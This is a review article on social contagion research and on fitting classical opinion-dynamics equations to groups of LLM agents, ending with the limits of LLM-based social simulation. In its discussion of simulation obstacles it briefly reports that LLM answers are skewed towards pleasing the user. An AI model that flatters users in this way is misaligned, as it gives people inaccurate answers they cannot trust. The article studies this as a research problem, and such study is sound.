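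A researcher who could measure daring could correct for it. Measuring age, education and income instead helps only if they capture everything about daring that affects jumping, or everything about daring that affects friendship. Shalizi and Thomas proved that without such measurements or strong extra assumptions, no analysis of observational data can separate influence from homophily, however large the sample.

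Controlling for past behaviour isn't enough either. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, imagines two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because injuries have recently forced both to give up running. Pat gains weight within months, and Lee gains it by the end of the year. Even if they weighed the same at the start, someone who didn't know about the injuries would think Lee had followed Pat.

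Shalizi and Thomas also tested the argument about direction in a simulation of 400 people. People with similar hidden traits were more likely to be friends, and each person named one friend, preferring those near the middle of the range. The trait affected how fast an outcome such as weight grew, but nobody influenced anyone. The named friend's apparent effect on the person who named them was still larger than the reverse effect in about 77 per cent of 5,000 runs, instead of the expected half or so. Christakis and Fowler accept that this can happen under certain conditions, for example if people named as friends differ systematically from those who name them. They doubt that real social networks meet these conditions to any great extent. Neither side can settle the point without measuring the hidden traits.

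Researchers can also mistake the effects of copying for the effects of social type. Shalizi and Thomas simulated people who copied their neighbours, much as in the voter model, in a network where people of the same social type were more likely to be connected. At the start, people's choices were unrelated to their type. After some copying, each type tended to make its own choice, and a survey researcher could easily have concluded that type caused the difference. In one run, the association later reversed, because it was a matter of chance which choice went with which type.

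### Randomised experiments

The obvious test, as Shalizi and Thomas put it, would be to push Joey off the bridge and see whether Ian jumps. Researchers can do something similar by encouraging randomly chosen people to adopt a behaviour and then watching their friends. If Joey is chosen at random, his daring doesn't affect whether he is pushed, so if Ian's behaviour changes, homophily can't be the reason.

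The largest such experiment took place on Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. Robert Bond, Fowler and colleagues published it in 2012 as *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*. About 98 per cent of the 61 million users saw a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had already clicked an "I Voted" button. One per cent saw the reminder without the pictures, and one per cent saw nothing. Public voting records showed that the reminder alone made no measurable difference to turnout, but that turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who saw their friends' pictures than in either of the other groups.

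The researchers estimated that the message produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through the friends of people who saw it. Each close friend who saw the version with faces made a user about 0.2 percentage points more likely to vote. The 280,000 figure is less certain because it comes from adding up tiny effects over an enormous number of friendships.

Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, studied in-person contact in a trial of 24,702 people in 176 isolated villages in Honduras. Health workers visited some households every month for 22 months to give advice on pregnancy, newborn care and childhood illness. The share of households visited was zero in some villages, 100 per cent in others, and between 5 and 75 per cent in the rest.

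The trial also compared picking households at random with picking a random household and then visiting one of its social contacts instead. The second method uses the friendship paradox, which is that your friends have, on average, more friends than you do. Someone with twenty friends can be reached through twenty people and someone with one friend through only one, so the method tends to find well-connected people without mapping the village's social network. With this method, health workers had to visit fewer households to reach a given level of uptake in the village.

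Two years after the first survey, Airoldi and Christakis compared 117 measures of knowledge, attitudes and practices. The visits had a significant direct effect on 33 of them, and a significant effect on 18 in households that had received no visits. If nothing had spread, about six of 117 tests would be significant by chance at the 5 per cent level, without correction for multiple testing. Some effects reached friends of friends. Knowledge spread more easily than practices, and people were more likely to pick up things that were easy to adopt.

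This is strong evidence of social influence, but it doesn't quite show that behaviour spreads like an infection. In an infection model, only someone who has adopted a behaviour can pass it on, whereas Airoldi and Christakis count any effect of the visits on unvisited households as contagion. For example, a mother who has never used zinc might tell her neighbour that it helps with diarrhoea, and the neighbour might then try it. Christakis and Fowler had similarly suggested that a person may come to accept weight gain, and stop encouraging friends to lose weight, without gaining any themselves.

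When the statistician Andrew Gelman described the 2007 obesity paper as "many times debunked" in 2024, Christakis responded with a long list of later research. He cited analyses that supported the original statistical method, other data sets that confirmed the findings on weight, and randomised experiments on social contagion, some from his own group, which had published them since 2010. He wrote that several laboratory experiments had found effects at up to three degrees of separation, and that the Facebook and Honduran experiments had found them at two. He also argued that the paper had stated its assumptions and made careful claims.

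Gelman (2024), in *Here's a useful response by Christakis to criticisms of the contagion-of-obesity claims*, apologized for using the word "debunked". He still thought the data in the 2007 paper were too sparse to support its claims, and Christakis disagreed. But Gelman accepted that social contagion of behaviour is real and that the paper had led to valuable research.

Gelman's distinction seems right. The experiments show that people affect what others in their network know and do, and homophily can't explain their results. None of them can confirm that a friend's weight gain raises a person's risk by 57 per cent, since nobody has randomly assigned people to become obese. The closest evidence Christakis and Fowler cite is a trial that randomly assigned some people to a weight-loss programme and found that their untreated spouses lost weight too. That supports influence on weight within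 a household, but it is little evidence of influence between friends who live hundreds of miles apart.

### One friend or several?

Even if a behaviour spreads, it may take more than the single contact that can be enough for an infection. In threshold contagion, people wait until several contacts have adopted a behaviour, and this changes which networks spread it best. For example, 1,000 people might form a ring, each linked to the two nearest people on either side, and each adopt a behaviour once two of their contacts have. If two neighbours start, the person next to them knows both and adopts, then so does the next, and eventually the whole ring follows. If everyone has four random contacts instead, the first two adopters will rarely share a contact, and the behaviour usually goes no further. Random links spread an infection faster, though, because they connect distant parts of the network.

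Damon Centola tested this in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). He placed 1,528 volunteers in artificial online communities, where each was linked to a few anonymous "health buddies" and received a message when one of them joined a health forum. Some communities were clustered, so that a person's buddies were often each other's buddies, and others had random links. About 54 per cent of people joined the forum in the clustered networks and 38 per cent in the random ones. Since Centola assigned people to their positions at random, similar people choosing to link to each other can't explain the difference.

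Clustering does not always help behaviour to spread. If a few people on the ring adopt after a single contact, long-distance links become useful again, because they let the behaviour start in new places. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, describe this as a balance between reach and reinforcement. Hsiao and Christakis (2026) found in three studies that targeting the best-connected people first may fail when those people are clustered together. In a simple contagion, they waste some of their influence by reaching the same friends, but a threshold contagion requires some of that overlap.

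It is hard to tell from observational data which kind of contagion is occurring. Under simple contagion, two friends who have adopted a behaviour also have more effect than one, but the second adds slightly less than the first. If one friend gives a 10 per cent chance of adoption, two give 19 per cent. A much larger increase looks like evidence of a threshold, but differences between people can also produce it.

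Suppose that enthusiasts pick up a new app from each adopting friend with probability 0.3, and everyone else does so with probability 0.05. Enthusiasts tend to know each other, so they make up 20 per cent of the people with one adopting friend and 80 per cent of those with two. Then 10 per cent of people with one adopting friend will adopt, and 43 per cent of those with two. The jump makes it look as though people need to hear from several friends, although everyone in the example follows simple contagion. Laurent Hébert-Dufresne, Samuel Scarpino and Jean-Gabriel Young found in *Macroscopic patterns of interacting contagions are indistinguishable from social reinforcement* (2020) that simple contagions can also give this impression when they interact. If two of them make each other easier to catch, their growth can look just like that of a behaviour that needs several contacts.

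Thresholds can also be mistaken for simple contagion. If half of a population needs one adopting friend, a quarter needs two and an eighth needs three, then 50, 75 and 87.5 per cent of people with one, two and three adopting friends will adopt. Simple contagion with $\beta = 0.5$ gives the same percentages after one round. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to keep watching the people who didn't adopt while their number of adopting friends stayed the same. Some of them will adopt later under simple contagion, but none will under fixed thresholds.

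In *Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (2025), Lee, Lazer and Riedl avoided the problem of enthusiasts by using a randomised experiment. In a nationwide marketing campaign, a company encouraged some customers to share a coupon for a mobile data product. Chance determined whether a person had one or two friends who received this encouragement, so the two groups should have been equally keen on the product. An earlier version of the study, *Complex Contagion in Viral Marketing* (2022), reports causal evidence of complex contagion, meaning that people responded to reinforcement from more than one friend. The data set is huge, and the released sample of 70,000 people is only about 3 per cent of it. But a data coupon costs little to try, and the number of friends it takes to sell one may be a poor guide to what it takes to change someone's diet or politics.

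### How far do cascades travel?

The comparison with infection also suggests that behaviour spreads in long chains, from one person to a second, then to a third, and so on. In *The structure of online diffusion networks* (2012), Sharad Goel, Duncan Watts and Daniel Goldstein traced how people adopted or passed on content and products in seven online settings, including communication services, games and microblogs. Most cascades were very small and ended within one step of the person who started them. Long chains accounted for only a tiny fraction of adoptions.

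A simple calculation shows why this is unlike an epidemic. Let $R$ be the average number of new adopters that each adopter recruits. If $R$ is below 1, a cascade that starts with one person reaches, on average,

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

people, and the share of them who are more than one step from the start is $R^2$. With $R = 0.2$, the average cascade has 1.25 members, and only 4 per cent of all adopters are more than one step away. An epidemic needs an $R$ above 1, at least until it runs short of people to infect.

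Something can become hugely popular online without passing along a long chain of people. In the largest cascades that Goel and colleagues observed, most of the adoption often took place within one step of a few dominant individuals, much as a television programme reaches its audience. A model of person-to-person infection could still reproduce the total number of adopters over time, so researchers need a record of who got the behaviour from whom to tell whether it passed from friend to friend.

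## Do the classical models describe groups of LLM agents?

Groups of LLM agents are much easier to experiment on than groups of people. A researcher can start 30 copies of one LLM, decide who reads whose messages and record everything they write. If the result is unclear, the researcher can reset the group and rerun the discussion with one thing changed.

The agents also seem closer than people to what the equations assume. Opinion-dynamics models usually give everyone the same rule, and copies of one LLM share one. The agents can act in rounds, so a simulation step can correspond to one round. Since 2024, several teams have fitted the classical equations to groups of LLM agents. The fits are often good, but the best equation depends on the LLM, the topic and the prompt, and agents sometimes agree for reasons that have little to do with the other agents.

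### Agents that follow the majority

The classical models fit LLM agents most closely in an experiment where the opinions had no meaning. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, gave each agent one of two opinions, called "k" and "z", and half the group started with each. At every step they picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and their opinions, and asked which opinion it would support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

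Let $m$ be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second, so that $m$ is 0.2 when the group is split 60 to 40. For nine of the ten LLMs tested, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh(\beta m)\right]$$

where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call $\beta$ the majority force. If it is 0, the agent tosses a coin. If 60 per cent of the group hold the first opinion, an agent chooses it with a probability of 0.60 when $\beta$ is 1, much as in the voter model, and 0.77 when $\beta$ is 3.

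A spin in a magnet follows the same rule if it interacts equally with every other spin, and $\beta$ then stands for the inverse of the temperature. The physics of magnets therefore predicts what the group will do. If $\beta$ is below 1, no majority lasts. Above 1, one side keeps a majority, but complete agreement takes more. Once everyone agrees, each agent still strays with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$, so in a group of $N$ about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ agents stray per round. This is less than one agent if

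$$\beta > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$$

De Marzo and colleagues find the same threshold by calculating how much $m$ fluctuates. The time to full agreement grows only logarithmically with the group's size above the threshold but exponentially below it, so a large group below the threshold will in practice never fully agree.

The threshold is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most LLMs, the measured $\beta$ fell as the group grew, so groups of each model could reach full agreement only up to a critical size. This was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. A group beyond its critical size may still come close to agreement. With a $\beta$ of 2, a group of 1,000 would settle with about 98 per cent on one side.

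The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. In the University of Konstanz press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, De Marzo said that all the LLMs obeyed the law of magnets "with just one number changing". The earlier version of the paper makes an exception for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities.

The law also depends on the labels meaning nothing. When the researchers called the opinions "yes" and "no", the LLMs strongly favoured "yes". Swapping the labels at random during the run cancels out a mild preference, such as one for "k" over "z", but with "yes" and "no" it produced a curve of a different shape. In a magnet, the simplest way to represent such a preference is an outside field $h$:

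$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh(\beta m + h)\right]$$

If $\beta$ is 2 and $h$ is 0.5, an agent in an evenly divided group says "yes" 73 per cent of the time. A researcher applying the law to a real dispute will usually need to know $h$ as well as $\beta$.

The critical size may reflect the prompt more than the group. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the measurement with six LLMs and found the same S-shaped curve. The agents always recognized a majority of three to one, but some missed weak majorities in long lists. When Itkin added the totals for each side to the prompt, GPT-4o's $\beta$ no longer fell as the group grew. GPT-4o also had no trouble with long lists when asked only which opinion was more common, and De Marzo and colleagues found that the LLMs counted long lists about as well as short ones. Apparently, GPT-4o can find the majority in a long list but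 doesn't do so reliably while choosing a side.

Two of the newer LLMs in Itkin's test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, had no critical size. Itkin's critical sizes for the other models can't be compared with the earlier figures, because Itkin counts any lasting majority as consensus. If one extra sentence in the prompt can remove the limit, it isn't a general law about how many LLM agents can agree.

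### Agreeing on a word

Agents can also reach agreement without seeing the whole group. In the naming game, two agents chosen at random each pick a word from a short list, and they gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its own recent games. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) found that groups of LLM agents settle on one shared word, as the classical model predicts and as groups of people do in the laboratory.

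They also introduced committed minorities, agents that always use a rival word, and found that a large enough minority could overturn an established convention. The classical theory predicts such a tipping point, but so loosely that the prediction is hard to contradict. A laboratory experiment with people put the tipping point at 25 per cent of the group, and studies of real conventions have put it anywhere from 0.3 to 40 per cent.

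Their third finding fits the classical model less well. Some groups consistently favoured one word even though single agents had no preference, which Ashery and colleagues call collective bias. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examined this in four LLMs, using 11 pairs of words with social meaning. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers its last five games can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers worked out an LLM's probability of choosing each word for every one of these memories, which no psychologist could do for a person, and used the resulting table to simulate large groups.

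In the classical naming game, a group can only amplify a preference that its members already have. The LLM groups sometimes did this, but they also developed preferences when their members were neutral, or reversed the preferences their members started with. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A classical agent's preference is fixed, but an LLM agent's choice changes with its memory, so its first choice is a poor guide to what it will choose after a few matches and mismatches.

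Group size mattered here too, but in the opposite way from De Marzo's game. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60 per cent of runs with three agents, 72 per cent with ten, 98 per cent with 100 and nearly all runs with 1,000. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but their effect averages out in a large one. Flint and colleagues could predict the outcome in large groups with equations from statistical physics for the average behaviour of many particles, but they had to use the LLM's own table of probabilities because the ready-made rule for the agents did not work well.

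However, the results in the table come from only one prompt. To avoid triggering the LLMs' safety training, the researchers asked each LLM to predict what a "Player 1" would choose. The LLMs' preferences might differ in a more natural conversation.

### A pull towards one opinion

These games have no subject matter, but the equations of DeGroot and of Friedkin and Johnsen describe people who hold views about something. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tested eight such equations on discussions of climate change, vaccines and gun control. The agents, in groups of 30, were copies of small open LLMs from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

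The agents were connected in a random network, and each had one of five stances on a statement, from complete opposition (−1) to strong agreement (+1). Before each post, the agent received a reminder of its stance and up to ten posts by its neighbours. It then wrote a short private justification, followed by the post. Another language model turned the post into a number by comparing it with a text for the statement and a text against it. For each LLM and topic, the researchers fitted the equations to 24 discussions and tested them on eight others.

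Most of the equations are parts of a single one:

$$z_i(t+1) = \lambda_{\text{self}}\, z_i(t) + \lambda_{\text{neigh}}\, \bar z_i(t) + \lambda_0\, z_i(0) + \lambda_b\, b$$

Here $z_i$ is the agent's opinion, $\bar z_i$ is the average opinion of its neighbours, and the four weights add up to 1. The first two terms alone give DeGroot's model. The third is Friedkin and Johnsen's stubbornness, which pulls the agent back towards its initial opinion. The last is a model bias term, which pulls every agent towards the same stance $b$, regardless of its initial opinion or its neighbours' opinions. Some versions add homophily by giving a neighbour less weight the further its opinion is from the agent's, which is a gradual form of bounded confidence. Two versions leave out the neighbours.

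For Llama 3.1 agents discussing gun control, the errors on the test discussions, added up over a whole run, were:

| Equation | Error in the mean | Error in the variance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | 2.87 | 0.64 | 3.24 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen | 2.87 | 0.63 | 3.24 |
| DeGroot + homophily | 2.69 | 0.63 | 3.09 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen + homophily | 2.69 | 0.61 | 3.07 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen + bias | 0.51 | 0.67 | 1.27 |
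| Friedkin–Johnsen + homophily + bias | 0.51 | 0.67 | 1.27 |
| Bias and starting opinion, no neighbours | 0.52 | 0.67 | 1.27 |
| Bias only, no neighbours | 0.58 | 0.73 | 1.49 |

Stubbornness and homophily made little difference, but the bias term cut the error in the mean by 82 per cent. Across the three topics, the cut was 81 to 88 per cent for Llama 3.1 and 56 to 66 per cent for Qwen3. For Gemma 3, it ranged from 85 per cent on vaccines to 14 per cent on climate change, where the Wasserstein distance rose. The result for Llama 3.1 on vaccines was much the same with 60 agents. Fitting a separate weight for every pair of connected agents did little or nothing to improve predictions of new discussions.

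The equation did almost as well when it left out the agents' neighbours, and slightly better on some topics. Unlike the models that Moor-Smith and Carpentras fitted to surveys, it does predict change, but in the Llama 3.1 groups that change had very little to do with neighbours.

Adding the bias term to Friedkin and Johnsen's equation made it worse at predicting how divided the agents were. The error in the variance grew by between 6 and 21 per cent in all nine combinations of LLM and topic. The bias term is therefore useful for predicting where the average opinion of such a group is heading, but researchers still lack a good equation for polarization.

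### Where a gun-control discussion ends up

The fitted weights show how little the starting opinions mattered. For Llama 3.1 on gun control, they were:

- $\lambda_{\text{self}} = 0.6686$
- $\lambda_{\text{neigh}} = 0.0041$
- $\lambda_0 = 0.0383$
- $\lambda_b = 0.2891$, with $b = 0.8513$

Suppose that the average opinion of an agent's neighbours equals the average of the whole group. This is exactly true if everyone reads everyone, and only roughly true in a random network. The group's mean opinion $m$ then follows

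$$m(t+1) = (\lambda_{\text{self}} + \lambda_{\text{neigh}})\, m(t) + \lambda_0\, m_0 + \lambda_b\, b$$

where $m_0$ is the mean at the start. The mean comes to rest when $m(t+1)$ equals $m(t)$. Since the weights add up to 1, that happens at

$$m^* = \frac{\lambda_0 m_0 + \lambda_b b}{\lambda_0 + \lambda_b} = \frac{0.0383\, m_0 + 0.2891 \times 0.8513}{0.3274}$$

A group that starts at −0.5, moderately against the statement, ends at about 0.69, and one that starts at +0.5 ends at about 0.81. Both groups end up clearly in favour, and the gap between them shrinks from 1 point to 0.12. Under DeGroot's rule and the same assumption, each group's mean would never change, so the gap would stay at 1 point.

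The distance from the resting point shrinks by about a third at each step, so the group that starts at −0.5 is at −0.11 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.67 after ten. Someone who saw only the end of the discussion might think that the supporters had persuaded the others, but with a $\lambda_{\text{neigh}}$ of 0.0041, the agents hardly influenced one another.

The formula for the resting point doesn't include the weight on neighbours. Neighbours pull agents closer together but don't move the average, so even a group whose members respond strongly to each other can end up where the bias term pulls it. On gun control, for example, Gemma 3's agents gave their neighbours a weight of 0.165, nearly as much as the 0.172 on the bias term. But their $\lambda_0$ was only 0.0017, so groups that start at −0.5 and +0.5 would end at 0.39 and 0.40.

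### What the bias term may contain

The bias term $b$ includes anything that pushes all the agents' scores in the same direction, so Probine and colleagues warn against reading it as the LLM's own opinion about gun control. Part of it is probably a stance the LLM acquired in training. The term tended to help most on vaccines, and they suggest that developers' efforts to stop LLMs from spreading health misinformation may pull even agents with an anti-vaccine role back towards the medical consensus.

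But an LLM may also tend to agree with whatever statement it is discussing, like the agents that preferred "yes" to "no". In that case, reversing the statement would reverse the apparent opinion. The prompt may also contribute, since it requires new reasons and examples each time, and these may be easier for an LLM to produce for one side.

Scoring errors could also create a false bias towards agreement. When the researchers rated 100 of Llama 3.1's posts on climate change by hand, they found that the automatic scores were reliable for strong agreement but noisier for scepticism. Before an agent has posted, the program scores the description of its stance. A sceptic might start near −0.5, then write an equally sceptical post that the program scores as 0, and so seem to have become neutral. If this happened to all the sceptics, the fitted equation would include this bias even though no agent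 had changed its stance.

$\lambda_0$ never exceeded 0.04, even though reminding the agents of their stance before every post should have made them more stubborn. This may be partly because the starting score comes from a different kind of text than all the later scores.

### The same discussion with six LLMs

The most direct way to separate an LLM's own drift from the influence of other agents is to leave the other agents out. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) did this with six LLMs, most of them much newer and more capable than those in Probine's study. In the group discussions, ten agents talked about electric car subsidies for 20 rounds, and each read all the others' statements. The agents ranged from a sceptical rural mechanic to an enthusiastic early buyer of electric cars.

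After each round, the agents answered six survey questions on a seven-point scale. Three were in favour of subsidies and three against, so an agent that agreed with everything would score 0, which removes one possible source of bias in Probine's measurements. In a control condition, the agents kept answering the survey but neither wrote nor read statements.

All groups started with the same spread of opinion, a standard deviation of 0.47. The table gives the spread after 20 rounds and the equation that best described the discussion. The last column comes from a second experiment, about a four-day working week.

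| LLM | Spread without discussion | Spread with discussion | Best equation, car subsidies | Best equation, four-day week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | Unclear | Friedkin–Johnsen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | Friedkin–Johnsen | Friedkin–Johnsen |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | Friedkin–Johnsen | Friedkin–Johnsen |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.35 | 0.21 | Common pull | Polarizing |
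| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | Friedkin–Johnsen | Friedkin–Johnsen |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | Polarizing | Friedkin–Johnsen |

The common-pull equation draws all agents towards one point, much like Probine's bias term, and the polarizing equation draws them towards the two ends of the scale.

With the same personas, questions and number of rounds, one LLM's agents nearly reached consensus, while another's kept most of their disagreement. The LLMs ranked similarly on both topics by how much their agents converged, but the best-fitting equation changed for some of them. It could also change with group size. In groups of 20 over 40 rounds, the common-pull equation described GPT-4.1 best in three runs out of five. How much an LLM's agents converge therefore seems to be a fairly stable property of the LLM, unlike which equation fits them best.

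In the control, which had no discussion, opinions still moved closer together in every group except GPT-4.1's. The most striking case was Claude Opus 5, whose agents ended up with about the same spread of opinion whether they talked or not. Yet Friedkin and Johnsen's equation described their discussions best in all five runs, by a wide margin. Judging by that fit alone, anyone would conclude that the agents had persuaded each other. Discussion may still have changed where individual agents ended up, but the narrowing of opinion isn't evidence that it did.

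The result was different when Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave the agents more committed personas, such as a climate scientist convinced that subsidies are a moral necessity. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its assigned side, whichever of the five LLMs in this test it ran on. With discussion, all the GPT-4.1 agents still did, but only 60 per cent of the Claude Opus 5 agents did, and the Claude agents' final spread was 0.18 instead of 0.41. So Claude Opus 5 does respond to other agents, but whether this changes the spread depends on a sentence or so in the prompt.

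These equations did beat a null model that predicts no change in opinions. Given only the starting opinions, the fitted equation for GPT-5.6 Sol had a typical error of 0.12 over the discussion, compared with 0.38 for the null model. For Claude Sonnet 5, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.26 to 0.24. The comparison used the same discussions as the fitting, so it shows that the equations can be calibrated but doesn't validate them. Each LLM also had only three to five runs per condition.

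### Why the studies disagree

Other researchers have found the unmodified classical equations good enough. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents discussed "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds. DeGroot's equation fitted the DeepSeek V3 agents almost perfectly. It fitted the Mistral Large agents worst, with a total error more than 100 times that for DeepSeek V3.

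Some of this success comes from the prompt, in which the researchers told the agents to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions. That is close to DeGroot's rule in plain English. The topic probably helped as well, because the researchers made Noah fictional so that the LLMs would have no prior knowledge of him. Omitting a bias term therefore makes an equation only slightly less accurate here, though it would matter a lot if the agents were discussing a familiar topic such as vaccines.

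The test was also easier to pass. With five agents and a separate weight for every pair, the equation has 20 adjustable numbers to fit only 95 changes of opinion. He et al. did not test the fitted weights on new discussions or compare them with a prediction that opinions stay the same. If the agents agree early and then repeat themselves, almost any averaging rule will have a tiny error for the remaining rounds.

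Probine and colleagues mention several more studies with conflicting results. Samira Abedini and colleagues found DeGroot's or Friedkin and Johnsen's equation adequate for small groups, while Iris Yazici and colleagues found that LLM agents do not reach the consensus that DeGroot's model predicts. Da Ju and colleagues found that Hegselmann and Krause's bounded-confidence rule describes single steps well, but it could still forecast a whole discussion poorly. An agent's next opinion is usually close to its last one, so many equations look accurate over one step. An equation that is wrong by 0.02 in the same direction at each step can be off by 0.4 after 20 steps.

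The disagreement about homophily is partly about what the word means. In Probine's experiment, the program chose at random which of the neighbours' posts an agent would read, and the equation measured only whether the agent gave more weight to those it agreed with. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also let agents choose whom to listen to. GPT-4.1 agents mostly chose like-minded ones, and their final spread rose from 0.34 to 0.44. GPT-5.6 Sol agents did not choose this way and converged as before.

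Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, built homophily into the network by linking agents mainly to others with the same opinion. This tended to preserve disagreement, and the effect differed between the two LLMs they tested. However, the researchers supplied part of the rule for updating opinions. The agents said only whether they accepted, rejected or ignored an argument, and the program then moved their opinion by one point on a seven-point scale or left it unchanged.

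Some LLM agents' responses to peer pressure don't fit any of the standard equations. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told agents what percentage of their peers disagreed with them and asked for a final "yes" or "no". Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70 per cent disagreed, while GPT-4o mini changed its answer when only a minority did. Turning a "yes" into a "no" also took a different amount of pressure than the reverse, whereas the voter model, majority rule and DeGroot's averaging all treat the two directions alike.

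The classical equations also use only the agents' current opinions and, in Friedkin and Johnsen's case, their initial ones. Itkin gave DeepSeek agents different message histories and found that the earlier messages had about 47 per cent as much weight as the latest one. This may not be a serious problem, because the effect faded after a few messages and could be captured by adding a few terms to the equation.

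Nearly all these results come from groups in which every agent runs on the same LLM, which won't be true on an open platform such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Probine's fitted values suggest what might happen in a mixed group. Suppose half the agents in a gun-control discussion run on Llama 3.1 and half on Gemma 3, everyone reads everyone, and the average starting opinion in each half is neutral. On its own, a Llama group would settle at 0.75 and a Gemma group at 0.40. Together, the Llama agents would still settle at 0.75, but the Gemma agents would move up to 0.51, because they give their neighbours far more weight than the Llama agents do. The LLM that responds least to others would have the most influence. This assumes that the weights stay the same when different LLMs meet, which Probine and colleagues did not test.

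## Do LLM agents make simulations of people more realistic?

Many researchers use LLM agents as stand-ins for people, for example to see how a population might react to a new tax before a government introduces it. For this purpose the agents must resemble people, which they can do at four levels:

- Believable talk: what an agent writes sounds like a person.
- Individual answers: an agent answers questions as the person it represents would.
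- Influence: agents change each other's minds when people would, and by as much.
- Group outcomes: a group of agents ends up as divided, or as cooperative, as a group of people.

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at another.

### What a single number leaves out

Supporters of LLM agents, such as Reji (2026) in *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion*, object that classical opinion models reduce a person's outlook to one number. People who argue about immigration may be thinking about housing, crime, culture or their duty to refugees, and they react to the day's news as well as to their friends. An LLM agent can take in all of this as text. It can accept one claim in a post, reject another and give its reasons, whereas an agent that averages numbers responds to an insult and a good argument in the same way.

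Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, hope for simulations so accurate that researchers can use the results as if they came from human subjects. This would make research cheaper and let researchers try out large policy changes without imposing them on anyone. Some early results are encouraging. In the largest test they cite, which included 70 preregistered experiments, GPT-4 predicted 91 per cent of the variation in average effects, after an adjustment for measurement error.

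They also describe five obstacles, which they think researchers can overcome. LLMs' answers vary too little, misrepresent some groups and are skewed towards pleasing the user. The answers may also come from processes unlike human thought, and may be wrong in situations that nobody has studied yet. A simple game shows the lack of variety. Two players each ask for 11 to 20 points and receive them, plus 20 more if their request is exactly one point below the other player's. People make many different choices, with a median of 17, while LLMs almost always choose 19 or 20.

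Training an LLM to avoid stereotypes can make it worse at imitating society. Such a model might make half of its simulated chief executives women, although men ran 90 per cent of Fortune 500 companies in 2024. For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend using simulations for pilot studies and exploration, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms.

### Sounding like people

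Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, think LLMs may well make those problems worse. They reviewed 35 studies that used interacting LLM agents to simulate human behaviour. Validation was mainly subjective in 22 of them, and entirely subjective in 15 of those 22. The researchers, paid raters or another LLM judged whether the agents seemed human, or the researchers pointed out a resemblance to some well-known social pattern. Most studies also relied on a single run, even though an LLM can reply differently to the same prompt.

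The published version of the review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), gives the field some credit because about half of the studies made at least one objective comparison with outside evidence, which older agent-based models often lacked. But many of the comparisons tested the wrong thing. Suppose a researcher simulates a social media platform to learn how its recommendation algorithm affects users. The researcher needs to know whether the agents share, reply and follow as real users do, because the algorithm works through those actions. Showing that the agents' posts read like real posts is of little use for this purpose.

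Reji's own simulation illustrates the difference. 100 agents discuss an anti-immigration march in Dublin over 15 simulated days. A small LLM writes each agent's posts from a persona, recent news and the agent's earlier posts, with instructions to change its stance only gradually. A separate formula then updates each agent's beliefs, using numbers for traits such as conformity and trust in peers. Even if nobody could tell the posts from real ones, we wouldn't know whether the formula was right. Reji presents the program as a way to test theories, not to forecast, but a theory of influence needs the same evidence whether or not the agents can write posts.

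LLMs also bring a problem that older models, such as Axelrod's, didn't have. Their training data include social science, so a group of LLM agents that forms echo chambers may be repeating a pattern from published research.

Larooij and Törnberg argue that LLM agents also work poorly as thought experiments. A simple model, such as the one of segregated neighbourhoods, is useful because a reader can follow every step. When LLM agents segregate, the cause may be anywhere in the prompt or the model's billions of parameters.

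### Predicting one person's answers

The best evidence for LLM agents concerns individuals' answers. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five short experiments. They repeated these tests two weeks later. The researchers gave an LLM each person's interview and asked it to answer as that person.

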